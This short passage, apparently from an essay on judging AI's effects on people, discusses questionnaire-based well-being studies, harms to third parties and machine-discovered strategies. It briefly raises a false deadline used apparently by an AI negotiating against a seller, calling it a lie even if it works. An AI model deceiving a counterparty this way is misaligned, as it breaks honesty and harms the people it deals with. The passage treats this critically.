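The choice of questionnaire can change the conclusion. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI made people less lonely but had no significant effect on their mood or broader well-being. Questionnaires for users would also miss effects on other people, such as a seller who receives a lower offer. Some objections do not concern well-being at all. For example, a false deadline is a lie even if it works. The network-puzzle researchers also note that people may have left some strategies untried for good reasons,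 such as ethical concerns, and that adopting machines' discoveries could affect human autonomy.
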